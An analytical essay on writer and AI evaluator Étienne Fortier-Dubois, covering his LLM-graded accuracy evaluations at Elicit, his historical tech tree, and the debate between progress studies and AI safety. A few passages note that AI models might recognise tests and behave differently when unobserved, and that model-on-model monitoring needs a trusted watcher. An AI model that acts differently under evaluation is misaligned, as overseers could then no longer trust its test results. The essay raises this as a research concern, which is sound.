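# Étienne Fortier-Dubois on AI and technological progress

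## Who is Étienne Fortier-Dubois, and what is Hopeful Monsters?

Étienne Fortier-Dubois is a writer and programmer in Montreal. He publishes a weekly newsletter, *Hopeful Monsters*, and built the historical tech tree, an interactive map of inventions and the links between them, which he presented in *The Universal Tech Tree*, published in Asterisk in 2025. He also works at Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant for people who read scientific papers, where he measures how accurate the assistant's answers are. His view of AI is interesting because few people both write about the history of technology and check how often a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) misreads a paper.

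### From evolutionary biology to AI evaluation

Fortier-Dubois studied biology before moving into software. On his online résumé, he lists an honours degree in biology from McGill University in Montreal, with a thesis on toads, and a European master's degree in evolutionary biology, from 2014 to 2016, during which he moved between research groups. In Sweden he worked on fossil data from Siberia, and in France on theoretical models of biological innovation, or how living things come to have features that their ancestors lacked. At Harvard he worked under Joe Henrich, a leading researcher on cultural evolution, the study of how customs and techniques vary, spread and pass from one generation to the next, somewhat as genes do. His work there dealt with phylogenetic trees, the branching diagrams of descent that biologists draw for species, in the context of human societies.

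His current interests are closely related to these. In his profile at the Roots of Progress Institute, an American organisation that supports writers on progress, he says he is most interested in the "historical, cultural, and evolutionary aspects of technological progress". His résumé shows his training, but it lists the topics he worked on without the findings, so a reader cannot deduce from it how he thinks invention works.

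In 2017 he went back to McGill for a second degree, in computer science. During the summer of 2018 he worked there under the machine-learning researchers Joelle Pineau and Audrey Durand, mining the medical literature on vascular surgery to help identify which patient characteristics a model should use to predict the outcome of an operation. The technique proved useful where patient data were scarce. He then worked as a software engineer at Druide informatique, on programs that handle natural language, and from 2021 he took on freelance and independent projects. In one of these, the Journal of Accessible and Well-Written Science, he tried to make scientific papers less tiring for other scientists to read. The journal is now on hiatus.

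Fortier-Dubois joined Elicit in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Elicit's software searches the scientific literature, sorts papers by relevance and pulls facts out of them. He describes his work there as managing "gold standard" data (human-checked answers used as an answer key), running evaluations, and adjusting the prompts (written instructions) given to the model.

Elicit has published three posts about this work under his name. The most informative is *Trust at scale*, from July 2024, for which Adam Wiggins wrote an early draft. It starts from the problem that language models misunderstand instructions, overlook answers and invent plausible ones, but having a machine read the papers gains little if a person must check every answer. Elicit therefore needs a way to check answers in bulk, and Fortier-Dubois compares the candidates on scale (how quick and cheap the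 check is), trust (how accurate it is, and how well it fits the purpose of the task) and flexibility (how easily it adapts to a new kind of question). Staff who read the paper do well on trust, up to the limits of their expertise, but they must start again after every change to the software. The crowd workers Elicit used to hire through Surge AI cost less than experts but lacked specialised knowledge. Public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of questions with known answers, are fast to run, but Elicit doesn't choose the questions.

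The remaining option is to have a second language model check the first one's work. Fortier-Dubois objects that an untrustworthy model does not become trustworthy because another untrustworthy model has checked its work. His answer is to bring in human judgement at two points.

At one of them, people score a batch of answers by hand and calculate how often the marking model's scores match theirs. If it gives a "yes" far more readily than they do, they rewrite its prompt or choose a different model, and then score again. Elicit calls this a meta-eval, an evaluation of the evaluation. The other human contribution is the gold standards, which serve as an answer key. Suppose the question is what treatment the participants received in a trial of ashwagandha, a medicinal herb. The gold standard gives the extract, the daily dose and the eight-week duration, and Elicit's answer adds a brand name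 and the number of tablets. The marking model only has to check whether the two mean essentially the same thing, which is much easier than working out from scratch whether an answer about a paper is right.

He is fairly frank about the problems with this arrangement. Models that act as judges tend to favour their own output, and Elicit sometimes got more trustworthy results by having an Anthropic model mark an OpenAI model's output, or the reverse. Any change to the marking model or its prompt required repeating the human comparison, so Elicit was still using older versions of GPT-4 for some of this work in 2024. The answer keys, called "gold standards", also contained mistakes.

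In March 2025 Elicit published his account of how the company had tested its tool for systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a single question. The evaluators checked whether the software would keep the papers that human reviewers had kept in 58 published reviews. It kept 93.6% of them, but threw out only 62.8% of a set of irrelevant papers. Elicit argues that losing a relevant paper biases a review, while keeping an irrelevant one only wastes time. This seems right, but the 94% in the post's opening summary covers only the relevant papers.

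To test fact extraction, the evaluators used a language model to grade Elicit against 128 vetted answers, and Elicit scored 94%. Elicit had earlier found that grading by a language model agreed with grading by hand 89% of the time. Because the two methods disagree on roughly one answer in nine, a language model is an imprecise way to measure an error rate of 6%. Outside checks were, if anything, more favorable. VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm, compared 1,511 extractions with the work of experts and found nine wrong. These results are for the product as it was in early 2025, and the post ends by inviting readers to try it.

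Fortier-Dubois tests whether a model's answer matches the paper, not whether the model is safe. Safety testers look for harm a model could do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or deceive the people supervising it. A model's results on his tests don't show whether it is dangerous. His work does overlap with safety research in one way, because safety researchers also use models to watch other models and have to ask why anyone should trust the watcher. He does not pursue the connection in *Trust at scale*, which focuses on accuracy throughout.

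He appears to still hold the job. Elicit's *Our team* page lists him as a staff member who specialises in "designing evaluations of Elicit's AI outputs". Another version of the page has the same description under the title "Eval Specialist".

### The newsletter and its name

Fortier-Dubois started the newsletter before he had the job, and first called it *Atlas of Wonders and Monsters*. It was running by late 2021, when he published a piece there about a series of discussion evenings on the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. He was still using the old name when he passed a hundred consecutive weekly posts, but had changed it to *Hopeful Monsters* by the summer or autumn of 2025. In his Roots of Progress profile, he puts the unbroken run at 210 weeks, a little over four years. The newsletter directory Reletter lists 225 issues.

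AI is a small part of what he writes about, judging by the essays that he and Reletter list. He has argued that nobody should ever write a date with the month first, imagined a world in which Carthage defeated Rome, and reviewed a film of the *Odyssey* before watching it. Other recent pieces are about Mozart as a performer, the ethics of voting, and masculinity and femininity. "We Need Polycentric Cultures of Progress" is closer to the history of technology. AI doesn't appear in any of the nine titles, though the essays themselves may discuss it.

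The current name comes from a dispute in biology. Richard Goldschmidt, a German-American geneticist, coined the phrase "hopeful monster" in 1940. (NCSE's *Whence Hopeful Monsters* corrects a passage that credits Darwin with it.) Goldschmidt proposed that grossly abnormal mutants may have played a considerable part in large-scale evolution. The Scientist's article *Stephen Jay Gould* gives the example of a five-legged frog, which once in a while might find another like itself, breed, and start a new species. Nearly all such mutants fail, but a hopeful monster is the rare one whose deformity happens to suit some way of life. Biologists call a single mutation with such a large effect a macromutation.

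Gradualists, the orthodox school, think that natural selection builds new forms out of many small differences over a great many generations, and that every form along the way has to be good enough to survive. They ridiculed Goldschmidt. His reputation recovered somewhat after 1972, when the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and change in comparatively short bursts. These bursts can still last for thousands of generations, and they require no giant mutation. In a 1980 essay, Gould found better candidates for monsters among fruit flies with homeotic mutations, which put one body part where another belongs, such as a leg in place of an antenna.

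The hopeful monster has had few defenders as a biological idea. In *Hopeless Monsters* (2008), the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne complained that the notion "pops up every few years" that one mutation could produce the jaws of vertebrates or the first feathers. He compared it to a toy clown that bounces back up whenever a child knocks it down.

The hopeful monster works better as a metaphor for technology. It suggests that something new in kind can arrive in one jump, that most such jumps fail, and that success depends on whether the world has a place for the result. The comparison breaks down over intention, because an inventor can study a failed design and keep the good parts, which an organism can't do. The metaphor is also in some tension with Fortier-Dubois's own tech tree, which is meant to show how each invention is linked to earlier ones. New Books Network's *The Universal Tech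 Tree* opens its introduction to the project by denying that innovations are "bolts from the blue".

It is hard to say how much of this Fortier-Dubois intends. The closest he comes to explaining the name is his subtitle, "Culture, technology, and other macromutations". The word "other" implies that culture and technology are macromutations too, so he is plainly borrowing from the biology and perhaps half joking. He does not explain the name or call AI a hopeful monster on his résumé or in his Roots of Progress profile. He had "monsters" in the title a year before ChatGPT appeared, which counts against reading the name, or at least that half of it, as a judgment that AI is monstrous but may yet turn out well.

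### Progress studies, AI safety and the 2025 fellowship

Progress studies is a movement that examines how scientific, technological and economic progress happens and how to get more of it. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen named it in a 2019 article for *The Atlantic*. Its writers ask, for example, why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, or why building a railway now costs so much. Most of them think material progress is very good and that people have come to take it for granted, and many want to change laws and institutions to speed it up.

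AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. These harms include criminal misuse, accidents, and a loss of human control over AI that could lead to human extinction. The technical work includes testing models for dangerous abilities and trying to make them reliably do what their developers intend. The political work includes campaigns for regulation or slower development, and this is what people in AI safety and people in progress studies most often disagree about.

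Fortier-Dubois has a formal tie to progress studies. In 2025 he won a place in the Blog-Build Intensive, a fellowship for writers on progress. The Roots of Progress Institute (2025) reported more than 400 applicants and 51 finalists for this third cohort. It had planned to accept 25 fellows but accepted 31, fewer than one applicant in twelve.

His selection as a fellow does not imply a position on AI. The fellows' subjects include pesticides, apprenticeships, immigration and trains, and they do not share a line of work on AI. Another fellow, Steven Adler, is a former OpenAI safety researcher who writes about AI safety and about the world after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In its entry for Fortier-Dubois, the institute mentions AI only in his job title. It describes his interest in the history, culture and evolution of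 technology and says that he is working on the tech tree.

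## How does he explain technological progress, and where does AI fit?

In his Asterisk essay, Fortier-Dubois argues that every invention, even one of Thomas Edison's, descends from something older. Sometimes the ancestor is something in nature. According to legend, the Chinese court official Cai Lun invented paper after watching wasps build a nest. More often the ancestor is another technology, which the inventor improves, relies on or combines with something else.

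His opening example is the movie camera. In the mid-nineteenth century, Samuel Colt made the revolver a commercial success. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen, who wanted pictures of Venus crossing the sun, borrowed its revolving mechanism for a camera that took several photographs in quick succession. The French scientist Étienne-Jules Marey used Janssen's idea to build a "photographic gun" that recorded movement. Edison met Marey in Paris in 1889, and two years later he and William Dickson, an inventor at his laboratory, had developed the kinetograph, usually regarded as the first movie camera. Nobody knows what Edison and Marey discussed, so Fortier-Dubois describes Marey's influence on Edison only as likely.

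If you draw every invention as a point, and every link of this kind as an arrow from the older invention to the newer one, you get what mathematicians call a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each arrow runs one way. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, which must be true if every arrow points forward in time.

"Tree" is a loose name for this, because each point in a true tree has a single parent. Inventions often have several, and lines that split long ago can join up again, as when Janssen borrowed a mechanism from a gunsmith. The species in the phylogenetic trees that Fortier-Dubois worked on as a student can't borrow from each other this way, so a bat can't acquire feathers from a bird.

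The arrows also stand for different kinds of relationships. Fortier-Dubois's description of the project, in beSpacific's blog post *Historical tech tree*, lists "prerequisites, improvements, inspirations, and so on". The telegraph was a prerequisite for weather forecasting, because before it news travelled more slowly than the weather. Colt's revolver only inspired Janssen, who might have hit on some other mechanism without it. Taking every arrow to mean "could not have existed without" would therefore overstate how much technologies depended on earlier ones.

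### What goes into the tree

Fortier-Dubois defines a technology as a piece of knowledge that humans create intentionally, for a practical purpose rather than for its own sake, and that takes some physical form. Spears and light bulbs qualify, but works of art, sports, theological ideas, political events and business models do not. He admits that every part of the definition has exceptions. Vulcanisation, which hardens rubber, was discovered by accident. People value musical instruments for their own sake, software is barely physical, and some animals make simple tools. He also says that future technologies may come from artificial intelligence, though a definition limited to humans would strictly exclude them.

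He then has to decide what counts as one invention, since innovation is continuous and a timeline needs separate points. His rule of thumb is that a technology probably deserves a place if it has its own Wikipedia page. It must also give people a new capability, so he includes the Benz Patent-Motorwagen of 1885 but leaves out later car models unless they amount to something new, like the hybrid electric car of 1900. For the same reason, the tree shows little about how inventions spread from one region to another.

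Every entry needs a single date. He uses the earliest known evidence for ancient technologies and prefers the first practical version for modern ones, though people can disagree about which version that is. For example, the Soviet scientist Oleg Losev had a working light-emitting diode in 1927, American companies reinvented it in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard made the first practical displays in 1968.

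A reader of Open Culture's *A Visualization of the History of Technology* objected to the 1859 date for the rechargeable battery, saying that ancient peoples had batteries too. Fortier-Dubois replied in the comments that he usually leaves out curiosities like the Baghdad "battery", an ancient jar that some people believe produced electricity. When several people invented the same thing independently, he lists only the first, unless the versions had different consequences, as the three or four inventions of writing did.

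He collected the inventions and links by hand instead of having software extract them, mainly because he wanted to build his own mental model of the history first. He worked mostly from Wikipedia and consulted books and scholarly articles when a claim looked doubtful. Language models wrote much of the code for the display.

When he wrote the essay, the tree had over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 links. In June 2025 Open Culture reported 1,886 technologies and 2,180 links (its headline said 1,889 innovations). By May 2026, he told New Books Network, there were 2,250 technologies and 3,000 links. The number of links per technology rose from about 1.1 to 1.3. If every technology after the first had exactly one parent, there would be just under one link per technology, so the first version had only slightly more links than a simple family tree. Between the second count and the third,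 he added about 360 technologies and 820 links, or more than two links for each new technology. The early tree seems to have had so few links largely because he hadn't done the research yet.

### From silk to the computer

The best example of the method is the chain that leads from silk to the computer. People in China were producing silk by 6500 BC. It reached Europe in the Middle Ages, and Lyon, in France, became a centre of the industry. Patterned silk is slow to weave, because before each pass of the shuttle somebody has to lift exactly the right threads. In the eighteenth century a succession of inventors tried to automate the work, and one of the things they came up with was the punch card. The holes in the card determine which threads the loom lifts, so a weaver can change the pattern by changing the cards. Fortier-Dubois gives the punch card two parents, paper and the musical organ.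 (Some organs could already play themselves, following a pattern of pins on a turning cylinder.)

Around 1800 this work led to the Jacquard loom, which later inspired the English mathematician Charles Babbage. Babbage designed the difference engine, a mechanical calculator, and the analytical engine, a mechanical computer. The loom's influence is better established for the analytical engine, which Babbage meant to control with punched cards but never finished. Herman Hollerith then built tabulating machines that processed data on punched cards, which the United States used for its 1890 census. Hollerith's company was an ancestor of IBM, and Fortier-Dubois sees the origins of the twentieth-century computer there.

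The computer also descends from a second line of inventions, in electronics. In 1857 the German glassblower Heinrich Geissler made a glass tube of thin gas that glowed when a current ran through it. People bought such tubes as novelties. Physicists later used a variant of the tube to discover the electron. The same line of inventions led in 1904 to the thermionic diode, from which the electronics industry grew. All but the earliest computers draw on both this line and the card-reading machines.

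Silk led to other technologies. Manufacturers developed artificial silk and used a very similar process to make cellophane. Cellophane led to Scotch tape in 1930, and in 2004 physicists used sticky tape to extract graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

Fortier-Dubois's links trace how computers came about. They don't establish New Books Network's claim, made when introducing the project, that without the loom "we wouldn't have the computer". A record of what happened can't settle whether a world without silk would have computers, because engineers might have found another way to feed instructions and data to a machine if they hadn't had punch cards.

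### Does a tech tree make history look inevitable?

The tech tree comes from games, most famously Sid Meier's *Civilization* (1991), in which players unlock new units and buildings as they research each technology. Critics say such trees make progress look linear, predetermined and directed at a goal. Fortier-Dubois agrees with them about the games, whose designers have to give players interesting choices, but thinks the criticism mostly doesn't apply to a much larger tree designed to be accurate.

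He is clearly right that technological progress is not "linear", since its history branches from silk to both IBM and graphene. He also has good evidence that it is not "predetermined", although he uses that evidence only to show how surprising the dates of inventions can be. People could blow glass by the first century BC, and an hourglass is little more than blown glass and sand, but apparently nobody made one for more than thirteen centuries. The earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks in Europe.

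I take the objection about contingency, the possibility that things could have gone otherwise, to be harder to answer.

In August 2025, louisfd94 started a thread called *Historical Tech Tree* on the forum Hacker News. One commenter, UncleMeat, remarked that historians tend to dislike this sort of approach. Fortier-Dubois replied that historians would then never build such a tree, that he thought they were wrong, and that he hadn't heard from them much. UncleMeat answered that the approach "eliminates all contingency from the past" and that it was worrying to do so much work on the history of science without talking to the people who study it.

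UncleMeat has a point, because Fortier-Dubois's rules leave out much of what would show the contingency. He dates an invention from its first practical version, which excludes failed prototypes, and lists only the first inventor, which excludes rivals. He told New Books Network that people wrongly see inventions as miraculous because they miss "the unsuccessful prior attempts, the false starts" and the small improvements. Someone browsing the tree will miss most of those too. He partly concedes this in the same interview, saying the format "discretizes inventions more than would be ideal".

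Other commenters on Hacker News complained about gaps. One thought the tree gave far too little weight to metallurgy, precision machining and basic science, so the gas turbine appeared without the advances that led to it. A former archaeologist pointed out that a single entry for clothing, dated to 168,000 years ago, covered both the T-shirt and the arctic jacket. The archaeologist also found the definition inconsistent. The tree includes nixtamalization, a treatment that makes maize more nutritious, but the people who developed it probably didn't do it for that purpose.

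The complaint about metallurgy is only partly right. A user called croddin wrote a program with GPT-5 to count the descendants of each invention in the tree's data. Control of fire had the most, with 585, followed by charcoal (444), iron (422) and iron smelting (419), so early metalworking is well represented. The tree is weaker on later work, in which metallurgists improved alloys by a few per cent at a time and toolmakers gradually made their machines more precise. Few of these steps give people a new capability on their own, so his rule leaves out most of them, even though together they may make a jet engine possible.

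Fortier-Dubois did not reply about metallurgy, but he redated the screw-cutting lathe to 1800 after a commenter traced an error of about 25 years to Wikipedia. He also added a missing link from Chinese writing to woodblock printing. He explained that when an entry has no ancestors or no descendants, it is "almost always just missing data".

### AI as a new branch

AI products appear in the tree under the same rules as every other technology. The essay describes a range from stone tools to robotaxis, and in croddin's count the robotaxi had the most ancestors of any technology, 253, compared with 242 for the Moon landing. The exact ranking means little because it depends on how thoroughly Fortier-Dubois has traced each line, but the self-driving car clearly builds on a long series of earlier technologies, as other inventions do. His rules may lead the tree to understate progress in AI, as they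 do with alloys, because if a language model gets slightly better every few months, no single improvement may qualify for an entry.

At the end of the essay, he suggests that AI might be different after all. He writes that we may be "on the verge of automating further technological development". If so, the tree would record everything people had to invent before "a new tree branches out from it", and the connections in the new tree might be "more opaque to us". He also thinks it may be meaningful that he made the tree just as AI was becoming good enough to code most of it on its own.

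AI has ancestors like any other invention, but it may end the pattern that the tree records. AI's inventions would still descend from ours, so the graph would keep its mathematical form. But AI would be doing the inventing, and people might not be able to follow it.

Opacity would be the bigger problem for his project. He told New Books Network that the complexity of the technology around us is "a bit of an illusion", and that a connected history helps people make sense of it. Such a history couldn't help if nobody could trace the connections. He doesn't explain why they might be opaque. AI might combine ideas in ways too intricate for people to grasp, or it might invent things faster than anyone can read about them. The second problem seems more manageable, because a patient reader could still catch up on any one invention.

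In the same interview, a year after the essay, he was more cautious. He said he had no direct knowledge of formal research environments, but he expected AI to speed up many parts of research and invention. He thought it would become easier to get started but harder to contribute anything truly new. He said custom software and data analysis had already become far easier, while other bottlenecks would remain "for the foreseeable future". This sounds like faster human research, which is much less than a new tree. He may not have changed his mind, though, since he was asked how AI is changing science now.

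He does not derive any of this from the tree. In the Asterisk essay, he warns that we can't extrapolate from it to the next big technology, just as knowing political history doesn't necessarily help anyone predict current events. According to the project description in beSpacific, the tree helps with prediction only "in the weak sense" that knowing history gives people a better model of the world.

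We also can't predict AI's effects on society from the tree. An invention inherits ideas and components from its ancestors, but its effects depend on what people use it for, how much it costs and what it replaces. The revolver and the movie camera share a mechanism, but people use one to kill and the other to entertain. The Geissler tube led to neon lights, X-rays and television. So AI's effects won't necessarily resemble those of the loom and the census machine just because it descends from them. In *No True Scotland*, the newsletter writer criticalmaas asks when history is a good guide to the future of technology and which cases count as evidence. For AI, a good comparison would be with a machine that changed people's lives in a similar way, such as by making the same kind of work cheaper, whether or not the two are related.

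## How does he treat fears about technology, and where does that place him on AI risk?

Fortier-Dubois has written more about what AI may do to invention than about what it may do to people. In his Asterisk essay, he doesn't say whether he would welcome AI that automates invention, whether AI could kill everyone or escape human control, whether it will take jobs or hurt artists, or whether governments should regulate it. His newsletter has more than 200 issues, so his silence in one essay doesn't mean he has no opinion.

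He does have an argument about why people fear technology in general, which he makes in the same essay without mentioning AI.

### Why he thinks people distrust technology

James Burke, the science historian who presented the 1970s television series *Connections*, worried that people depend on technological systems that very few of them understand deeply. Fortier-Dubois starts from this worry but doesn't mind the dependence in itself, since a person can live well without knowing how computers, money or airplanes work. He thinks people lose trust in technological solutions to their problems when everything seems "vaguely magical" and relies on experts whose work nobody else can check.

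He gives two examples. Many people prefer lifestyle changes to GLP-1 receptor agonists, the appetite-reducing drugs that include Ozempic, as a way to deal with obesity. To deal with climate change, they would sooner end capitalism than try geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. He thinks one reason among many is that few people know how technological progress works or how often it produces unexpected solutions.

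He also thinks complexity helps "harmful fears" take root, and gives the anti-vaccine movement as an example. Such fears slow the search for new solutions and limit how many people benefit from existing ones.

His remedy is to teach people where technologies came from. He cites the historian Stephen Davies, who observes that people recognise the dates of battles and revolutions more readily than the dates of great inventions. Davies speculates that this neglect makes people pay less attention to technological solutions, and so contributes to the "Great Stagnation", the relative slowness of recent technological progress. Fortier-Dubois's own evidence is what he learned by building the tech tree. Before then, he hadn't really known that Wi-Fi is just the use of certain radio frequencies, or that refiners get kerosene from petroleum by fractional distillation. He says he is still no expert but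 now has a reasonable understanding of how the modern world works.

This is one man's experience, and he says he compiles lists of inventions for fun. It shows that history can make technology less bewildering, but he gives no sign of having distrusted technology to begin with, so his experience isn't evidence that history makes people trust it more.

Vaccines are his best example, since the fear of them is mostly mistaken and leads to deaths. But people also feared vaccination when it was simple. In nineteenth-century Britain, a large movement opposed the smallpox vaccine, which doctors gave by scratching cowpox material into the arm. Many members objected because the government had made vaccination compulsory, and teaching them the vaccine's history would not have addressed that objection.

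The GLP-1 example is weaker. Millions of people now inject these drugs without knowing how they work, probably because they have seen them help someone they know. The geoengineering example is weaker still, because some climate scientists who understand the technology well oppose it. They ask who would set the temperature, and how fast the planet would warm if the spraying suddenly stopped.

Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of the magazine *The Argument*, has a different explanation of why people oppose new technology. Roots of Progress Institute's *Culture* summarises a talk Demsas gave at Progress Conference 2025, a gathering of the progress movement in Berkeley. Demsas argued that technologists tend to say technology is cool, or that the United States needs it to compete with China. These arguments appeal to investors and other technologists, but most people want to hear how it will improve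 human lives. If Demsas is right, many opponents of a technology understand it well enough but don't see how it would benefit them.

People who object to a new technology can sometimes see that they will lose from it. Dean Ball, a policy writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives an example from the early American railways, quoted in Roots of Progress Institute's *AI Protopia*. Trains kept hitting livestock that wandered onto the tracks. Under most precedents the railway companies would have had to put up fences, but courts in the Northern states thought the country needed railways quickly, so they made the neighbouring landowners do it. Ball tells the story to show how the law has balanced innovation with accountability. A farmer who complained about the ruling understood trains and objected to paying for the fence.

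Many complaints about AI are like the farmer's. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator may know exactly how the software works and that its maker trained it on illustrators' pictures.

### Does the argument apply to AI?

Fortier-Dubois's argument does work for fears that come from unfamiliarity. Someone who asks a chatbot for references and gets a list of papers that don't exist may conclude that the machine is out to deceive people. It helps to learn that a language model produces plausible text, and that an invented reference can look as plausible as a real one. This explains the mistake better and tells the person what to check.

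The argument works less well when the experts are puzzled too. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses "situational awareness", meaning signs that an AI system registers facts about its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. His worry doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. He treats these signs as a symptom of something very complex inside the systems "which we can neither fully explain or predict", and calls this "inherently very scary".

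Immunologists know things about vaccines that the public doesn't, so it makes sense to spread that knowledge. But nobody can teach the public how a large AI model arrives at its behaviour if the people who built it don't fully know. They can explain how they trained it, but the training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and no engineer chose what each number does.

One good reply is that people have often used inventions long before they could explain them. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, decades before scientists established that germs cause disease, and doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They relied on results, and had reason to keep using a treatment if it helped most patients and harmed few.

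Fortier-Dubois's evaluations at Elicit work in much the same way, since customers can judge the software by its published error rate without understanding how a language model works. Such evaluations seem to me more likely to reduce distrust than the history of technology, because they directly address the complaint that nobody can verify what the experts do.

However, this kind of testing assumes that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That is true of aspirin, but an AI model that can recognise a test might behave differently, which is why situational awareness matters so much to people who work on AI safety. This is a small worry for software that copies drug doses out of papers, and a much bigger one for a system that runs a power grid or supervises other AI systems.

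Another difficulty with telling people to learn about the technology they fear is that some of the most worried people know it best. Yoshua Bengio's research helped create modern AI. Royle (2026) reported in *The scientist who helped create AI says it's only "a matter of time"* that Bengio expects AI eventually to replace every job, including trades such as plumbing, and thinks that people who work at a computer are already under threat.

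Bengio could still be wrong. A computer scientist is a good judge of what machines will be able to do, but whether every job disappears also depends on what the machines cost, what the law permits and when customers prefer a human. Experts also disagree about the larger dangers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. So people can't settle the question by learning as much about AI as the experts know.

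### What if a few people could do enormous harm?

Another objection is that science keeps making difficult things easier, and one of those things may be killing very large numbers of people. Only a government can build a nuclear weapon today, because producing the enriched uranium or plutonium takes a great deal of industry. Making a dangerous virus might one day take only a small laboratory and a few skilled people, and an AI model that could replace some of that skill would make it easier still.

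The risk of such an attack depends heavily on how many people are able to carry it out. Suppose one in a million of them would try in any given year. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance of an attempt in a year is about one in a thousand. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%, even though each person is no more likely to try. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a society could be safe for a long time and then quickly stop being safe.

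History offers little reassurance here. For most of the past, nobody had the means to kill everyone, so it is a poor guide to what will happen when many people do. The evidence is also skewed by selection, because anyone who studies the history of technology lives in a world that survived it, however lucky that survival was.

The best reply from the progress side is that stopping progress is dangerous too. Natural pandemics will keep coming with or without more research, and the same research that might help an attacker also produces vaccines, tests and treatments. Someone who fears an engineered virus should want scientists to be able to design a vaccine in days. Fortier-Dubois's complaint about the anti-vaccine movement is strong here, because a society whose members refuse vaccines gives up one of its main defences.

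But the defence has to be ready before the attack. Fortier-Dubois says that technological progress tends to surprise people with solutions they didn't foresee, and his own tree includes examples. It also includes the hourglass, which was invented more than thirteen centuries after it could have been. If such a simple invention can come so late, it would be rash to count on a defence against a new weapon being ready in time. Somebody has to worry about the weapon early enough to start work on the defence.

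That kind of fear is useful, and he leaves room for it, since calling the anti-vaccine movement's fears "harmful" doesn't imply that every fear of technology is. He gives no rule for telling useful fears from harmful ones, but his essay's history of the bicycle helps. The modern bicycle of 1885 was called the safety bicycle because riders had much less far to fall than from a penny-farthing, whose seat was about five feet off the ground. The bicycle craze led to the first motorcycles and cars. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle business, drove the propellers of their first airplane with a chain borrowed from bicycles. He tells this story to show how one invention leads to another. It also shows that people can make a technology safer without holding it back, since much of modern transport descends from the safer bicycle.

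Inventors usually make things safer by learning from accidents. A penny-farthing rider who fell off, for example, could redesign the bicycle. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction think there might be no second attempt. If they are right, inventors could not rely on learning from accidents with AI, where failure would do the most harm.

### Progress studies and AI safety

The progress studies and effective altruism movements argue about the risks of technology, but they have a lot in common. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much of the work on AI safety. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier, who edits Asterisk, discusses the two movements with Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute. Collier begins by saying that both movements came out of a mixture of "California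 techies" and "wonky economists", regard technology as the main thing shaping human life, and want to know how people can steer it.

They disagree largely because they expect different things to happen if nobody intervenes. People in progress studies tend to think that progress is fragile. The Roots of Progress Institute calls it "not automatic or inevitable" and says that the nineteenth century's belief in technology gave way to distrust in the twentieth. Crawford thinks that this distrust slowed progress. On this view, every exaggerated fear is harmful because it may stop people from building something useful.

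People in AI safety more often assume that AI will keep improving whatever they do, since companies and governments are competing to build it. If so, a one-year delay does fairly little harm, because the benefits will still come, while the harm from a serious mistake might be permanent.

Both sides could be right, about different technologies. Americans nearly stopped building nuclear power stations after the 1970s, partly out of fear, so progress there was fragile. AI progress has not stalled like this so far. Someone could consistently want less caution about reactors and more about AI, so a person's attitude to technology as a whole is a bad guide to their views on either.

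Fortier-Dubois is on both sides of this divide. When he writes about vaccines and the Great Stagnation, he describes progress as if fear could easily slow it. A few paragraphs later, he says humanity may be about to automate progress. He doesn't discuss how these views fit together, but they may well be compatible if AI ends the stagnation.

His remedy for distrust is close to Crawford's, though he claims less for it. Crawford wants schools to teach "industrial literacy", a basic understanding of how industrial civilisation works and why people need it, as part of building a culture that values progress. Pupils might learn what crops need to grow, or spend a day using only candles they had dipped themselves. Fortier-Dubois says that technology's "builders, like its critics" benefit from knowing the story so far, but he doesn't predict that the critics will change their minds. He also thinks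 the tree probably won't speed up innovation directly, "as progress studies people like Davies might hope".

Not everyone in the movement thinks complexity is mainly a problem of understanding. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, told the 2025 conference that modern systems have become so complex that they are "slowly strangling themselves". He argued that people can solve any problem by building a more complex system, except the problem of too much complexity. If he is right, a clear history of how these systems arose might make people feel better without making the systems work better.

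The movements also overlap socially. The conference took place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by effective altruists and rationalists, according to *Inside the Minds Building the Future*, an attendee's account. Rationalists are an online community that has worried about AI for many years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was a main speaker. Alexander Berger, head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued there that philanthropists should fund both progress and safety.

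Some of the fellows in Fortier-Dubois's cohort work on the dangers of technology. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, writes a newsletter called *Making AI Go Better*. Byron Cohen, who advised the White House on pandemic preparedness, writes about that and biotechnology. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, has advised politicians in Germany and worked as a lobbyist in Brussels and Berlin.

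Leicht reported on the conference's AI sessions and thought that AI would run into trouble with slow-moving institutions. People would need to build shortcuts quickly, but also have "the wisdom to realize when a shortcut is a mistake". In Leicht's view, this balance separates the progress movement from accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, and from statists, who want government to direct it.

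That may describe the movement's ideals better than its programme. The institute's selection of talks from the AI sessions includes one on how to start a frontier AI lab, by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Others covered free speech, AI in government and AI for science. None of the seven descriptions mentions extinction or loss of human control. Safety researchers are welcome in the movement, but the AI sessions seem to have been mostly about how to use AI and the obstacles to it.

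Fortier-Dubois has also commented on the effective altruists' online forum, where he defends a proposal that the movement should spend a small share of its time and money on aesthetics. He says that a movement which neglects its style will end up with a bland or bad one, and that a bold vision puts some people off but may rally even more. He writes as a friendly critic who knows the movement and sometimes says "we", but the comments are about art and architecture, and he doesn't mention AI in them.

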